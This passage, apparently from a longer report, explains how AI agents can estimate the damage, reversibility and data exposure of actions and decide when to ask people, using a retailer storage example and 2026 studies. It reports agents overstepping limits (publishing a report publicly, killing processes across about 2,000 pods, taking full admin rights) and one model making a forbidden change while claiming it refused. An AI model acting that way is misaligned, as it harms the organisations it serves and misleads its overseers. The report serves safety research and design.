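Anthropic describes three actions that Claude Code's screening model blocked inside the company, each of which would have spread harm in a different way. One would have exposed a single report to anyone on the internet, because the agent tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site after an upload to an internal drive failed. Another would have disrupted many systems, because the agent tried to kill processes across roughly 2,000 pods (small groups of programs that run together) and queued deletions that would have stopped training jobs on hundreds of processors.

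In the remaining case, someone asked for read-only access to billing, and the agent chose a cloud role with full administrative control of the account. The immediate damage from granting that role would be estimated at zero, but the role greatly increases what its holder could damage later. An agent that changes permissions therefore needs to estimate what the new permissions would let their holder damage, as well as the direct effect of the change.

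### Following the dependencies

To estimate an action's effect, engineers often start with a dependency graph, a map of which services and data rely on which others. If the checkout calls a payment service, and the payment service reads a customer database, a fault in the database can reach the checkout. An agent can start at whatever it plans to change and trace the connections to everything the change might affect. This gives it a list of possible problems, but not how likely or serious each one is.

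GuardedAct turns such a list into a score. Cai, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?*, built it to check the repairs that a language model proposes for a failing online service. The score for an action a is:

B(a) = Σ w(s) × p(s | a)

The sum covers every service s within three connections of the service that action a targets. The weight w(s) is the service's traffic on a scale from 0 to 1, and p(s | a) is the estimated probability that action a degrades service s. Cai and colleagues stopped at three connections because, in a pilot study, effects further away made up less than 2% of the degradation.

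The probabilities come from a simulation in which simple stand-ins for the services replay the last five minutes of activity. The simulator applies the action and tracks its effects for 60 simulated seconds. A service counts as degraded while its slowest requests take over 50% longer than before or its error rate is more than five percentage points higher. The "probability" is the share of those 60 seconds that the service spends degraded. A failure that is sure to happen and lasts 30 seconds therefore gets 0.5, which most readers would take to mean an even chance of failure.

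GuardedAct labels each score low, medium or high according to whether it falls in the lowest, middle or highest third of 50 past incidents. The labels therefore depend on the company's history, and a company with many severe outages on record could label a damaging action "low" even if its written tolerance rules that action out.

GuardedAct then calculates its "rollback confidence", which also reflects how easily staff could reverse the action:

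RC(a) = 1 − (B(a) ÷ B_max) × (1 − r(a))

B_max is the highest score among the repairs under consideration for the same incident. The reversibility score r comes from 30 hand-labelled recoveries. It is 0.90 for going back to an earlier configuration and 0.10 for a restart. By default, GuardedAct runs a repair automatically if its rollback confidence is at least 0.6 and otherwise sends it to a person.

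Dividing by B_max is a problem because it makes a repair's rollback confidence depend on the other repairs on the list. Suppose a restart has a score of 0.19 and is the most damaging repair on the list. Its rollback confidence is 1 − 1 × 0.9 = 0.10, so a person reviews it. If the language model also suggests a more damaging repair with a score of 0.95, the restart's rollback confidence rises to 1 − 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.82 and it runs automatically, although it is as risky as before. An organization could avoid this by replacing B_max with a fixed value based on its own tolerance.

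Cai and colleagues tested GuardedAct on a sample social network with 30 pods. They introduced five kinds of fault and ran 100 trials of each.

| Method | Trials that recovered within five minutes | Healthy services degraded by the repair | Repairs sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model acts directly | 64.0% | 25.6% | 0% |
| Fixed rules | 66.0% | 19.8% | 0% |
| Language model limited to five types of action | 78.0% | 14.2% | 0% |
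| GuardedAct | 87.4% | 5.2% | 35.0% |

More than half of the reduction in damage came from limiting the model to five types of action, which needs no simulation. People also helped GuardedAct in about a third of cases. Raising its threshold from 0.3 to 0.9 cut the rate of harm from 12% to below 2%, but also lowered recovery from 94% to 65% and raised the share of repairs sent to people from 5% to 80%.

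The method assumes that the dependency graph is complete, which is often untrue in a company that changes its systems every week. It can also approve a harmless-looking repair to the wrong service if the diagnosis was mistaken.

### One score for the retailer's volume

Suppose the retailer's agent applies the same formula to deleting the volume "reports-old". The reporting tool's settings mention the volume, but the agent can't tell whether any current report reads it, so it puts the probability of trouble at 0.5. The checkout might keep a forgotten file on the volume, and the internal wiki might display a few charts stored there.

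| Service | Traffic weight | Probability of degradation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkout | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Reporting | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| Internal wiki | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Total | | | 0.19 |

Reporting contributes 79% of the score and checkout 16%, but the weights measure traffic, and the retailer cares far more about sales. At its ceiling of $10,000 for a 20-minute outage, an hour without checkout could cost up to $30,000. If an hour without reporting costs $500 in staff time, the expected cost of an hour-long disruption is 0.05 × $30,000 = $1,500 for checkout, six times the 0.5 × $500 = $250 for reporting.

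Very different risks can also produce the same total. If the probability were 0.25 for checkout and 0.1 for reporting, the contributions would be 0.15, 0.03 and 0.01, which again add up to 0.19. Checkout would be five times as likely to be affected as before, but an agent given only the total would treat the two situations alike.

The score also leaves out permanent loss. After the deletion, the reporting tool might respond as quickly as before but have no data for last year. A 60-second simulation would not show that finance needs the files in three weeks. The agent should therefore keep the separate figures for each service and each kind of harm, even if it also calculates a total.

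### Learning what a change will break

A dependency graph flags every service connected to a change, including many that the change wouldn't break, and misses connections that nobody recorded. In *Software World Models*, Su, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to improve on this by training a language model to predict a change's "blast set", the components it will break.

They first collected examples by changing test systems and running the affected components to see which ones failed. They could restore a system to the same starting state and try a different change, so they knew that any difference in the outcome came from the change. One version of the method concentrated on places where earlier results had contradicted the dependency graph. They then trained a small, 3-billion-parameter model on up to 360 of these examples.

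To get a probability, the agent samples the model's prediction many times. If the checkout appears in 16 of 64 predictions, its estimated chance of breaking is 25%. The study's scoring deducted 0.25 for a broken component and 0.05 for a preventive fix, so a fix was worthwhile when the chance of breakage was above 20% (0.05 ÷ 0.25).

On new simulated systems, the model's predictions had an F1 score of 0.57, compared with 0.43 for following the dependency graph. F1 penalizes both missed breakages and false alarms, and its maximum is 1. The graph was still better for connections it contained, but the model was better at finding failures that spread through unrecorded connections, so an agent could reasonably use both.

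The training also improved decisions. In 40 tasks on simulated systems, the trained model left an average of 0.36 components broken per task, compared with 0.60 for the same model before training. On real software libraries, the figure fell from 0.39 to 0.31. The trained model still identified only half of the affected components in the libraries before acting, up from 28%. The gains may not come entirely from better predictions, because the trained model also made the decisions in these tests, and Su and colleagues did not compare it with a model that had ordinary extra training of the same length.

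A separate test used the forecasts to decide which components to fix in advance. Plans based on forecasts scored 0.757, compared with 0.685 for plans based on the dependency graph. But checking every component scored 0.826 with a penalty of 0.01 per check, and 0.780 with a penalty of 0.02. When the penalty is low, an agent should run the checks instead of relying on a forecast.

Forecasts were most useful for deciding when to do a full trial run. Doing one before every change gave a score of 0.823 and cost 0.050 per task. Doing one only when the forecasts suggested it was worth the money gave the same score for 0.010 per task.

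### Trying an action before committing to it

The easiest test is a dry run, in which a tool reports what it would do without doing it. If an agent expects to delete 40 files and the dry run lists 4,000, the agent has probably chosen the wrong folder. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, confirmed that two previews from a file-editing tool left the original files unchanged.

A dry run usually covers only the tool's direct effects. For the retailer, it would list one volume to delete but nothing about finance. The situation can also change between the preview and the action. Anthropic partly addresses this in Claude Code by giving its screening model the current state of a code repository before any command that could discard unsaved changes.

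A simulation can follow the consequences further, but agents do not necessarily use one well. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) let nine models simulate their actions in games, navigation and robot tasks. The simulator was an exact copy of the environment, so its predictions were accurate. Yet some models used it less than 1% of the time, and most did worse on average when they had it.

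These models are now old, and moving a robot arm has little in common with managing a company's storage. The study still suggests that an organization should not assume an agent will use a simulator just because one is available. GuardedAct avoids the problem by simulating every proposed repair and applying a fixed rule to the result.

In a staged rollout, the agent tests a change on a small part of the real system and watches for problems before continuing. For example, it could restart one of 20 identical servers and check the error rate before restarting the next. If the first restart fails, the other 19 servers are still working.

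Such real-world evidence is scarce for agents that run online services. In *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*, Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 22 systems based on language models. Only two could change anything in production, and neither had evidence from a controlled trial in production. In their view, only such a trial, measuring both recovery and harm, can establish what a system achieves in practice.

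Some actions cannot usefully be done in stages. Deleting a twentieth of "reports-old" would not show whether finance needs the rest, and emailing one customer's record to the wrong person is already a leak. Staging works only if the damage shows before the next stage, and people probably would not notice a missing quarterly file that soon.

### What an undo restores

If an action goes wrong, the damage depends on how much the organization can recover. Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for restoring the earlier state exactly. The organization must have a full record of that state. Whoever the agent is acting for must be able to restore it without anyone else's help. No outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed version. Their five classes of action follow from these conditions. The examples below are for an online retailer.

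| Class | What recovery requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing | Listing the storage volumes |
| Restorable | Putting back a saved earlier state | Editing a private file after copying it |
| Compensable | A further step with a known, limited cost | Cancelling a supplier's order for a fixed fee |
| Hard to recover | Help from a person or an outside process | Removing an employee's access |
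| Irreversible | No recovery is possible | Emailing customer records to an outsider |

*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (Metere, 2026) sorts actions into only two classes, reversible and irreversible. A file change is reversible if the agent's software holds a recent copy and can restore it without outside help. Deleting a file from a remote store that the software does not control is irreversible. Even informed people can disagree about how to classify an action. In *Can You Undo It?*, one author reviewed 148 of the draft ratings with help from an AI system, and the new ratings matched only 75 of them.

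An undo can also cause damage. In one set of experiments by Waghmare and Sufi, an agent edited a file, a colleague edited it later, and restoring the agent's saved copy then erased the colleague's work every time. A more careful method removed only the agent's edit if the two had changed different paragraphs. If both had changed the same line, it stopped and left the file unchanged.

The same thing happened with a database table that an agent had created and a colleague had added a row to. Deleting the table returned the database to exactly its earlier state, which destroyed the colleague's row. An agent that checks only whether the database matches its earlier state would count this as a perfect recovery. It also needs to check what other people have added since it created the table.

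When recovery is only partial, the agent can estimate the loss that remains. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) uses this remaining loss as the action's price. If an agent spends $40,000 on stock and the company could get 75% of it back, the price is $10,000.

These losses can add up quickly when several agents react to the same event. In a simulation by Mohammadi, 50 purchasing agents each had a limit of $50,000 per order, and the company would accept a total loss of up to $250,000. A price alert led many of the agents to buy at once. Every order was within its limit, but the combined loss averaged 2.4 times what the company would accept. A shared running total kept the combined loss within $250,000 in all 300 runs, but allowed only 14% of the purchases that the alert prompted. Mohammadi also found that the running total could fail if it assigned the wrong losses to actions or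 treated linked losses as independent.

### Lost data and missing approvals

*No Task Fails Every Time* (Khurdi, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of irreversible damage in its benchmark, AgentRelBench. Some damage is irreversible because the agent's tools can't undo it, as with a deleted record or a sent notification. Other damage can't be undone even if the organization restores every file, because the agent acted without authorization and nobody can give it afterwards.

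In the benchmark's main example, a company requires its Change Advisory Board to approve a particular IT change beforehand. An agent that skips this step can set the changed field back to its old value, but the board has still lost its chance to decide in advance. A safeguard that checks only the tool would classify the action as reversible and might let it through. Similarly, the retailer's agent could archive the finance team's volume and later restore every file, but it would still have moved customer data without the owner's permission.

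Khurdi tested nine models from six families on 20 customer-service and IT-support tasks, in 2,128 runs. Each run began with a fresh copy of the database. Afterwards, ordinary software compared the final database with the original and looked for irreversible changes outside the scope of the task. A wrong but authorized result counted as a failed task, not as damage.

Comparing the databases revealed harm that reading the models' replies or checking only the goal of the task would have missed. In 12 of its 16 runs on the approval task, Llama 3.3 70B made the forbidden change while saying it had refused. On the same task, three of the models caused damage in a total of 20 runs, and the test environment's own checks passed 18 of those runs because the damage was in fields the checks did not examine.

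All six families caused damage on the approval task, but no model damaged any task on every run. The highest rate was 12 runs out of 16. This makes a single test a poor guide to safety. If an agent causes damage with probability p on each run, the chance that k independent runs are all clean is:

P(no damage in k runs) = (1 − p)^k

Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model in the study, caused damage in 5 of 32 runs on the approval task, or about 16%. At that rate, a single test would miss the problem 84% of the time, and four tests would miss it just over half the time. Reducing the chance of missing it to below 5% would take about 18 tests.

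Across 13 combinations of model and task that caused damage during development, a single run missed the damage 80% of the time on average. For five combinations with models held out for the final test, the figure was 58%. Khurdi designed the tasks to produce damage on only some runs, so the results do not measure how often agents cause irreversible damage in ordinary work. Newer models may do better. The smallest model caused damage on seven of the 20 tasks, and the four most capable caused damage on only one each.

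The benchmark's severity ratings reflect how serious each change is, but not how many changes a run makes. One run reassigned 189 customer cases that it should not have touched and was rated "low" because reassigning one case is a minor change. A damage estimate should also include the number of records or systems affected. Otherwise, it would treat killing one process the same as killing processes on 2,000 pods.

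### Exposure depends on the audience

Downtime spreads through technical connections, but data exposure depends on who can read the data at its destination. Anthropic gives the example of a "push", which uploads code to a shared repository. Pushing code to the team's private repository is routine, but pushing the same code to a public one is a leak. Before a push runs, Claude Code's screening model now checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted.

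To estimate exposure, an agent therefore needs to know what the data contains, who can read it now and who could read it afterwards. Suppose the agent copies "reports-old", which six people can open, to an archive that 80 employees can open. The copy lets 74 more people read customers' names and addresses, but GuardedAct's formula would score this harm as zero because no service slows down and no file disappears. If the archive were public, the agent could not count the possible readers.

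Restoring a backup or closing the archive an hour later would not take back what people had already read or copied. Waghmare and Sufi therefore class any deliberate disclosure to outsiders as irreversible, even if the sender can delete the message. On the 0–10 scale Anthropic used to grade harm in real sessions, deleting rows from a live database is a 7 and leaking a company's entire source code is a 10.

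Exposure also depends on what the agent has already read. Fetching a web page is usually harmless, but an agent that has just opened a customer list could send some of it out in the web address it requests. Waghmare and Sufi tested a rule under which an agent that has read any data needs approval for every action that could send data out, unless the destination is on an approved list.

In recorded runs of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the rule would have stopped the harmful action in all 29 successful attacks that could be traced to a specific action, compared with 18 for a rule that required approval only before the agent changed something. All 11 extra catches came from treating web requests as possible leaks. Across 1,209 ordinary runs, the rule would have led to 1,904 approval requests, compared with 1,895 under the narrower rule. Because the runs had already happened, the test could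 not show whether the agent would have found another way to send the data.

### What the retailer's agent can establish

The agent can now check several facts about "reports-old" without changing anything. The access log shows that nobody has opened the volume in the past 60 days, which is as far back as the log goes. This rules out daily use, but a team could still be opening the reports once a quarter. A backup job includes the volume, but the agent finds no sign that anyone has ever restored from the backup, so it treats deletion as irreversible. It can use the free space and the rate of growth to estimate when the storage will fill up, with an allowance for busy sales days.

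It then lists the possible damage from each option separately.

| Option | Interruption | Permanent loss | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete now | Reporting may fail, and there is a small risk to checkout | About $12,000 if finance needs the reports | No new readers |
| Archive for 14 days, then delete | The same, until someone restores the volume | The same, but only after day 14 | New readers if the archive is less restricted |
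| Leave it alone | A 20-minute outage costing up to $10,000 if storage fills up | Possibly some orders | No new readers |

The agent still can't reliably estimate the chance that finance needs the reports. The dependency graph shows only that the reporting tool once used the volume, and neither a dry run nor a short simulation would reveal whether finance uses the reports only once a quarter. Someone in finance could probably tell the agent in a minute.

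## Deciding whether to act, ask or take a reversible step

Finance might need only a minute to answer a question, but an agent that asked about every uncertainty would be little help. It needs a way to tell which questions are worth someone's time. Since the 1960s, decision theorists have measured the value of an answer by how much it improves the expected result. An answer that couldn't change what the agent does has no value.

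### The value of an answer

Dong, Hu and colleagues apply this idea to agents built on language models in *Value of Information* (2026). The agent first works out the expected utility of the best action it could take now. It then considers each possible answer y to a question q, updates its beliefs, picks the best action for that answer and averages the results:

VoI(q) = Σ p(y) × max over a of EU(a | y) − max over a of EU(a)

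This difference is the value of information. The agent asks a question when this value exceeds the burden of asking. Leaving that burden aside, a truthful answer is never worth less than zero, because the agent can ignore it. It is worth zero if the agent would do the same thing whatever the reply.

In the online retailer example, the baseline is leaving the "reports-old" volume alone and paying $500 for more storage. Deleting the volume saves the $500 but has a 5% chance of causing a checkout outage. The agent does not know how much the retailer minds outages, because the $10,000 ceiling it has used so far came from one manager, and other managers may disagree. Suppose it thinks there is a 30% chance that the retailer is strict and would count an outage as a $40,000 loss, and a 70% chance that it is tolerant and would count it as a $2,000 loss. We assume for now that finance no longer needs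 the reports.

| Action | Strict retailer (30%) | Tolerant retailer (70%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | $500 − 0.05 × $40,000 = −$1,500 | $500 − 0.05 × $2,000 = $400 | −$170 |
| Leave | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Ask, then choose the better action | $0 | $400 | $280 |

Without an answer, the agent leaves the volume in place and gains nothing. A truthful answer is worth $280 on average because it lets the agent delete the volume if the retailer is tolerant. The agent should therefore ask the question if it costs $100.

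Expected regret gives the same figure. An agent that leaves the volume in place misses out on $400 if the retailer is tolerant, and a 70% chance of that makes the expected regret $280. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) proposes that people, too, ask when expected regret is high, so uncertainty matters most to them when a mistake would be serious.

Many agents instead ask whenever their confidence falls below a fixed threshold. The retailer's agent is 70% confident that deleting is the better choice, so it would delete under a 60% threshold and ask under an 80% one. Neither decision would change if a strict retailer valued the outage at $4 million. Dong and colleagues compared the two approaches, along with simpler ones, on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping. The value-of-information rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. The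 researchers supplied the payoffs, but an organization's agent usually has to estimate them.

### How archiving changes the decision

The third option is to archive the volume. Suppose that archiving costs $200 more than deleting, so it is worth $300, and that the agent can restore the volume within seconds if the checkout fails. Archiving is then worth the same to a strict retailer as to a tolerant one.

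If the agent got a truthful answer, it would archive for a strict retailer and delete for a tolerant one, for an average value of 0.3 × $300 + 0.7 × $400 = $370. It can get $300 by archiving without asking, so the answer is worth $70. If asking costs $100, the agent should archive the volume without asking.

The agent doesn't need the 70% estimate to reach this conclusion. The answer is worth at most about $95, whatever probability the agent gives to the retailer being tolerant, so a question about outages that costs $100 is never worth asking.

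Restore speed matters much more. If a restore took 20 minutes, archiving would carry the same outage risk as deleting and cost $200 more. The answer would again be worth $280, so the agent should ask.

Reversible steps also let people correct an agent afterwards. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) compares the value of asking first with the value of acting and being corrected. On household tasks, its method satisfied 56–59% of simulated users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask clarifying questions, while asking roughly a fifth as many questions. In a separate test where simulated users could easily correct a wrong answer, the method often calculated that asking first had no advantage.

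Corrections work only if someone notices the mistake while the agent can still undo it, and finance may not notice in time that a quarterly report is missing.

This matters once the agent allows that finance may need the reports. Suppose there is a 10% chance that finance needs them and won't notice within 14 days that they are gone. At the provisional price of $12,000, the expected loss is $1,200.

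| Action | Average if finance does not need the reports | Average with a 10% chance that it does |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | −$170 | −$1,370 |
| Archive for 14 days, then delete | $300 | −$900 |
| Leave | $0 | $0 |

Even a tolerant retailer would now lose $800 on average from a deletion. The agent should leave the volume alone whatever the retailer thinks about outages, so an answer about outages is worth nothing. An answer from finance is worth 0.9 × $300 = $270, because there is a 90% chance that finance does not need the reports and the agent can archive them. Even if the chance that finance needs them were only 1%, the answer would be worth $117. The agent should therefore ask finance about the reports before it asks anyone about outages.

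### What a question costs

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) divides the cost of a question into the interruption, the time the person spends answering and the delay to the task. The retailer's $100 might be $30 for 20 minutes of a manager's time and $70 for a seven-hour wait.

The delay costs less if the agent has other work to do on the same task. If that work would take seven hours anyway, waiting adds no cost. The question then costs only $30, and the answer about outages, worth $70, is worth having. Wang and colleagues prove that such work can make it best to ask immediately instead of searching the records first. In one of their examples, the chance that a person ends up answering rises from 50% to 75% when the agent has other work. An agent that asks more often than another is therefore not necessarily worse.

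The agent can also keep searching while it waits, and withdraw the question if it finds the answer. Once it has no other work, it should keep searching as long as

chance that the next search succeeds × (cost of answering + expected cost of waiting) > cost of a search

If asking someone would take $20 of their time and the expected wait would cost $40, while a search costs $1, another search is worthwhile as long as its chance of finding the answer is above 1 in 60. Each failed search lowers that chance, so the agent eventually stops searching and asks.

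Questions from several agents compete for the same person's attention. Wang and colleagues give an example with an urgent task whose answer is probably in the records and a less urgent one whose answer probably isn't. With only these two, the person should answer the urgent question first. If there is also a third task that only the person can resolve, they should start with the less urgent of the first two, because the agent with the urgent task will probably find its own answer and leave the person free for the third. Since the third task changes the order of the first two, no method that scores each question separately can always get the order right. In 864 simulated cases, a method that estimated how much each pair of tasks would delay each other cut costs by 18–31% on average compared with three standard rules.

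*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites a 2004 study by Piotr Adamczyk and Brian Bailey, which showed that the timing of an interruption affects how well people do a task. An agent with a question about old reports, for example, can wait to ask until a manager is between meetings.

All these calculations assume truthful answers, and a careless answer is worth less.

### When one action suits every possibility

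An agent can sometimes decide without estimating probabilities. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of four residents choosing an apartment. They want the one whose lowest ranking by any resident is as high as possible. One resident has not said whether they prefer Apartment 1 or Apartment 3. Whichever they prefer, no resident ranks Apartment 1 below third, and every other apartment is someone's last choice, so the agent can pick Apartment 1 without asking. Current models often ask in such cases anyway.

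The general rule is a shared-action criterion. For each preference p that the organization might have, let Γ(p) be the set of actions it would accept. The agent looks for actions that belong to all of these sets:

R = ∩ Γ(p), over every possible p

If R contains an action, the agent takes it. If each possible preference allows some action but no single action is acceptable under all of them, the agent asks which preference applies. If no action can satisfy the constraints, learning more about preferences will not help, so the agent proposes the smallest permitted change to a constraint. For example, if the retailer forbids deleting or moving anything and has no budget for storage, the agent should ask for $500 or an exception.

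The benchmark defines "accepted" as the best action in some tasks and any feasible action in others. The retailer's case, again assuming that finance does not need the reports, shows how much this difference matters.

| Options | Value of information, with a $100 question | Shared action, if accepted means best | Shared action, if accepted means better than leaving the volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete or leave | Ask | Ask | A strict retailer accepts neither action |
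| Delete, archive or leave | Archive | Ask | Archive |

If "accepted" means best, the agent asks in the second row because a tolerant retailer would prefer deletion to archiving. It would ask even if deletion were worth only $1 more and there were a one-in-a-million chance that the retailer was tolerant. If "accepted" means better than doing nothing, the agent may settle for a small gain when a quick question could have led to a much larger one.

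A definition between these two works better, in which the agent accepts any action whose payoff falls short of the best by no more than the cost of a question. Archiving is the best choice for a strict retailer and falls $100 short for a tolerant one, so the agent accepts it in both cases. If an action passes this test for every possible preference, its expected regret cannot exceed the cost of a question, so asking cannot gain more than it costs. The agent still needs a range for the payoffs, but not the probability of each preference.

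### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns a model's confidence scores, even unreliable ones, into sets of options with a known error rate. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) uses it in a system called KnowNo. A language model lists possible next steps for a robot and gives each a confidence score. KnowNo then removes the options with low scores. If one option remains, the robot carries it out, and otherwise it asks a person to choose.

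A developer sets the cutoff using past cases with known answers. Suppose the retailer has 99 old storage requests for which the system owners have settled the right action. For each request, the developer calculates one minus the model's confidence in that action. To allow an error rate of ε = 10%, the developer sorts the 99 results and takes the 90th smallest. If that result is 0.75, the agent keeps every option that the model rates at 25% or more.

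If the model gives archiving 60%, deleting 30% and leaving 10%, two options remain and the agent asks. If it gives archiving 80%, deleting 15% and leaving 5%, the agent archives. The method guarantees that

P(the right action is among the remaining options) ≥ 1 − ε

If people always choose correctly when the agent asks, the agent ends up with the right action at least 90% of the time.

KnowNo's guarantee holds even if the model's confidence is badly wrong, because a worse model leaves more options open and so the agent asks more often. In tests with a kitchen robot, where the target was a correct plan in 85% of cases, KnowNo reached 87% and asked for help in 67% of cases. Without help, the same model chose a correct plan 62% of the time. With the older GPT-3.5, which was biased towards certain answer letters, KnowNo still reached its target but asked for help in 86% of cases.

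The guarantee holds only if new cases come from the same distribution as the old ones, so a cutoff based on spring requests may fail during the holiday season. The model's input must also describe everything relevant, the agent must be able to carry out the chosen step, and people must give correct help. For tasks with several steps, Ren and colleagues calibrate on whole sequences because each step affects the next.

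The guarantee also holds only on average. If a tenth of the retailer's storage requests involve finance volumes, the agent could mishandle all of them and still be right 90% of the time. *From Debate to Decision* (2026), which uses conformal prediction to decide when a group of models should hand over to a person, acknowledges that its method does not guarantee safety for individual cases or subgroups.

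KnowNo treats all mistakes as equally bad. Conformal risk control, a related method, limits the average of a loss function the user chooses, so an organization could count a lost database as far worse than wasted storage. *ToolChain-CRC* (2026) applies this method to an agent's whole run, including searches and tool calls, because checking only the final answer can miss risks taken along the way. It also adds a version for conditions that change over time and a rule for when the agent should hand over to a person.

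### Asking for help to avoid irreversible errors

These methods need past cases to learn from, and organizations have few examples of irreversible damage. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study what an agent can guarantee when it starts with no experience, some errors are irreparable and it can ask a mentor what to do. If μₜ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at step t, given that none has happened yet, the chance of avoiding it altogether is

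μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T

An agent that is 99.9% safe at each step has only a 37% chance of completing 1,000 steps without a catastrophe, so a low average error rate is not enough to make a long task safe.

Their first result is that, in the worst case, an agent must either keep asking its mentor constantly or be nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could avoid one every time. But if the mentor's way of deciding is simple enough to learn, and advice about one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one, the agent can act alone in familiar situations and ask in unfamiliar ones. As the number of steps grows, the total extra risk compared with following the mentor approaches zero, and so does the share of steps on which the agent asks.

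*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this result to agents that must also do useful work. The agent's average performance approaches the mentor's, and the agent asks for help less and less often. The number of questions grows roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of features that describe a situation. Ignoring constants, a million steps would require about 32,000 questions with one feature and about 530,000 with ten. The researchers say the algorithm is not ready for practical use, partly because it must recognize unfamiliar situations perfectly.

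The theory supports having an agent ask when a case differs in important ways from those people have already settled, as "reports-old" does from "logs-old". The choice of mentor also matters, because the guarantee is only relative to that mentor. An agent that learns from an operations employee who knows nothing about the quarterly reports may learn to delete them.

### Limits that no benefit can override

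The value-of-information rule weighs every harm against the benefits, so a large enough benefit could justify publishing customers' addresses. Many organizations want to rule out some actions whatever the benefit. *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) suggests treating requirements such as privacy, legality and consent as hard or nearly hard constraints. The agent first removes the options that violate them, then weighs the benefits and drawbacks of the rest.

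Such a limit can also depend on whether the action can be reversed. *POLAR* (2026) describes a gate that blocks a tool call unless a hand-written catalogue lists an acceptable way to reverse it. In one set of tests, the gate improved average results for four of the six airline agents. The retailer could use such a gate to block the deletion of any volume without a tested backup.

Another approach is to rank requirements. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) would put complying with a shutdown instruction above helping with a task, so that no amount of help could make up for disobedience. A strict ranking works poorly when outcomes are uncertain. If avoiding data loss always came first, an agent would leave the volume as it is rather than archive it, even if archiving added only a one-in-a-million risk of loss, and the benefits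 would hardly ever affect the decision.

An organization can avoid this by setting a maximum acceptable risk and choosing freely among the options below it. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to human oversight. Its method picks the cheapest way to have people review an agent's work while meeting a reliability target and staying within any limit the organization sets on severe losses. The paper then tests that choice on new cases. Two agents that audited patient records were right 72.8% and 72.5% of the time on their own. To reach a 76% target, people had to review 39.2% of the first agent's work but only 29.6% of the second's.

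A common objection is that any such limit is arbitrary. Suppose a company forbids any action with more than a 1% chance of losing a database. An agent could then take a 0.9% risk to save $10 but not a 1.1% risk to save $1 million. The limit also doesn't keep the total risk low, because small risks add up over many actions. On this view, the company should instead set a high price on losing a database and let the agent weigh it like any other cost.

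The main reply is that an agent's probability estimates are too unreliable for this. Suppose a deletion would save $500, but losing the database would cost $5 million. The deletion is worthwhile only if the chance of losing the database is below 1 in 10,000. An agent that estimates it at 1 in 20,000 would go ahead. If the true chance is 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is $5,000, ten times the saving. The company would need a record of about 30,000 similar deletions without a loss to be confident that the chance was below 1 in 10,000.

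A model's confidence is a poor substitute for such a record. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) cites 2017 research that found modern neural networks poorly calibrated, although later work found that asking language models to state their confidence helped in some settings. The problem gets worse when an agent chooses actions by its own risk estimates, because the dangerous actions it approves will tend to be those whose risk it underestimated.

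This reply justifies hard limits for severe harms whose probabilities are poorly known, but not for a brief outage of the internal wiki, where an agent can reasonably weigh the harm against the benefit. It is also a reason to base limits on facts an agent can check, such as who owns a volume, rather than on probabilities it would have to estimate. The exact limit may still be somewhat arbitrary, as a speed limit is, but it can prevent more harm than a calculation based on bad estimates.

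A hard limit can also require the agent to ask a question even when the answer would give it little useful information. If the retailer forbids moving another team's customer data without consent, the agent has to ask permission before archiving "reports-old", even if it is certain that finance doesn't need the volume.

### When nobody can answer

People are not always available, and the cost of waiting can rise quickly. Suppose it is Friday evening, finance will be back on Monday and the retailer's storage will be full in 20 hours. If the agent waits and the checkout goes down, the average cost is 0.3 × $40,000 + 0.7 × $2,000 = $13,400.

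The agent should first search the records for the answer and continue any work that doesn't depend on it. If neither solves the problem in time, the agent should look for a step that keeps every option open. Buying storage for $500 is the best choice if the agent has authority to spend the money, because it leaves the reports untouched until finance can answer on Monday.

If the agent cannot buy storage but may archive the volume, it should archive it and restrict access to the same six people. It should also disable the automatic 14-day deletion until finance confirms that it doesn't need the reports. The agent should not treat a lack of reply as approval, especially from people who may not have seen the question.

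If no safe step is available, the agent may have to stop. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Plaut and colleagues, 2025) argues that agents are safer if they can choose to quit. But stopping halfway through a task can also do damage, for example if the agent has moved only half of a database. Before starting a task like this, an agent should know how to leave the system in a safe state if it has to stop, and whom to tell.

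The hardest case is when every way of preventing the outage would break a hard limit. If the agent may not buy storage and may not move or delete finance's data without consent, it should contact whoever is on call and can authorize an exception. If nobody responds, it should respect the limits and let the storage fill up. A retailer that would rather avoid the outage needs to write an emergency exception into its rules beforehand, such as permission to spend up to $500 on storage when nobody is available.

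## How well models judge when to ask or stop

Formulas can show when an agent should ask, but most deployed agents leave that decision to their language model's judgement. In 2026, researchers published several benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) that measure this judgement. On most of them, models acted when they should have held back, but on one, strong models mostly erred by asking when they should have acted.

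### Pairs of tasks that differ in one detail

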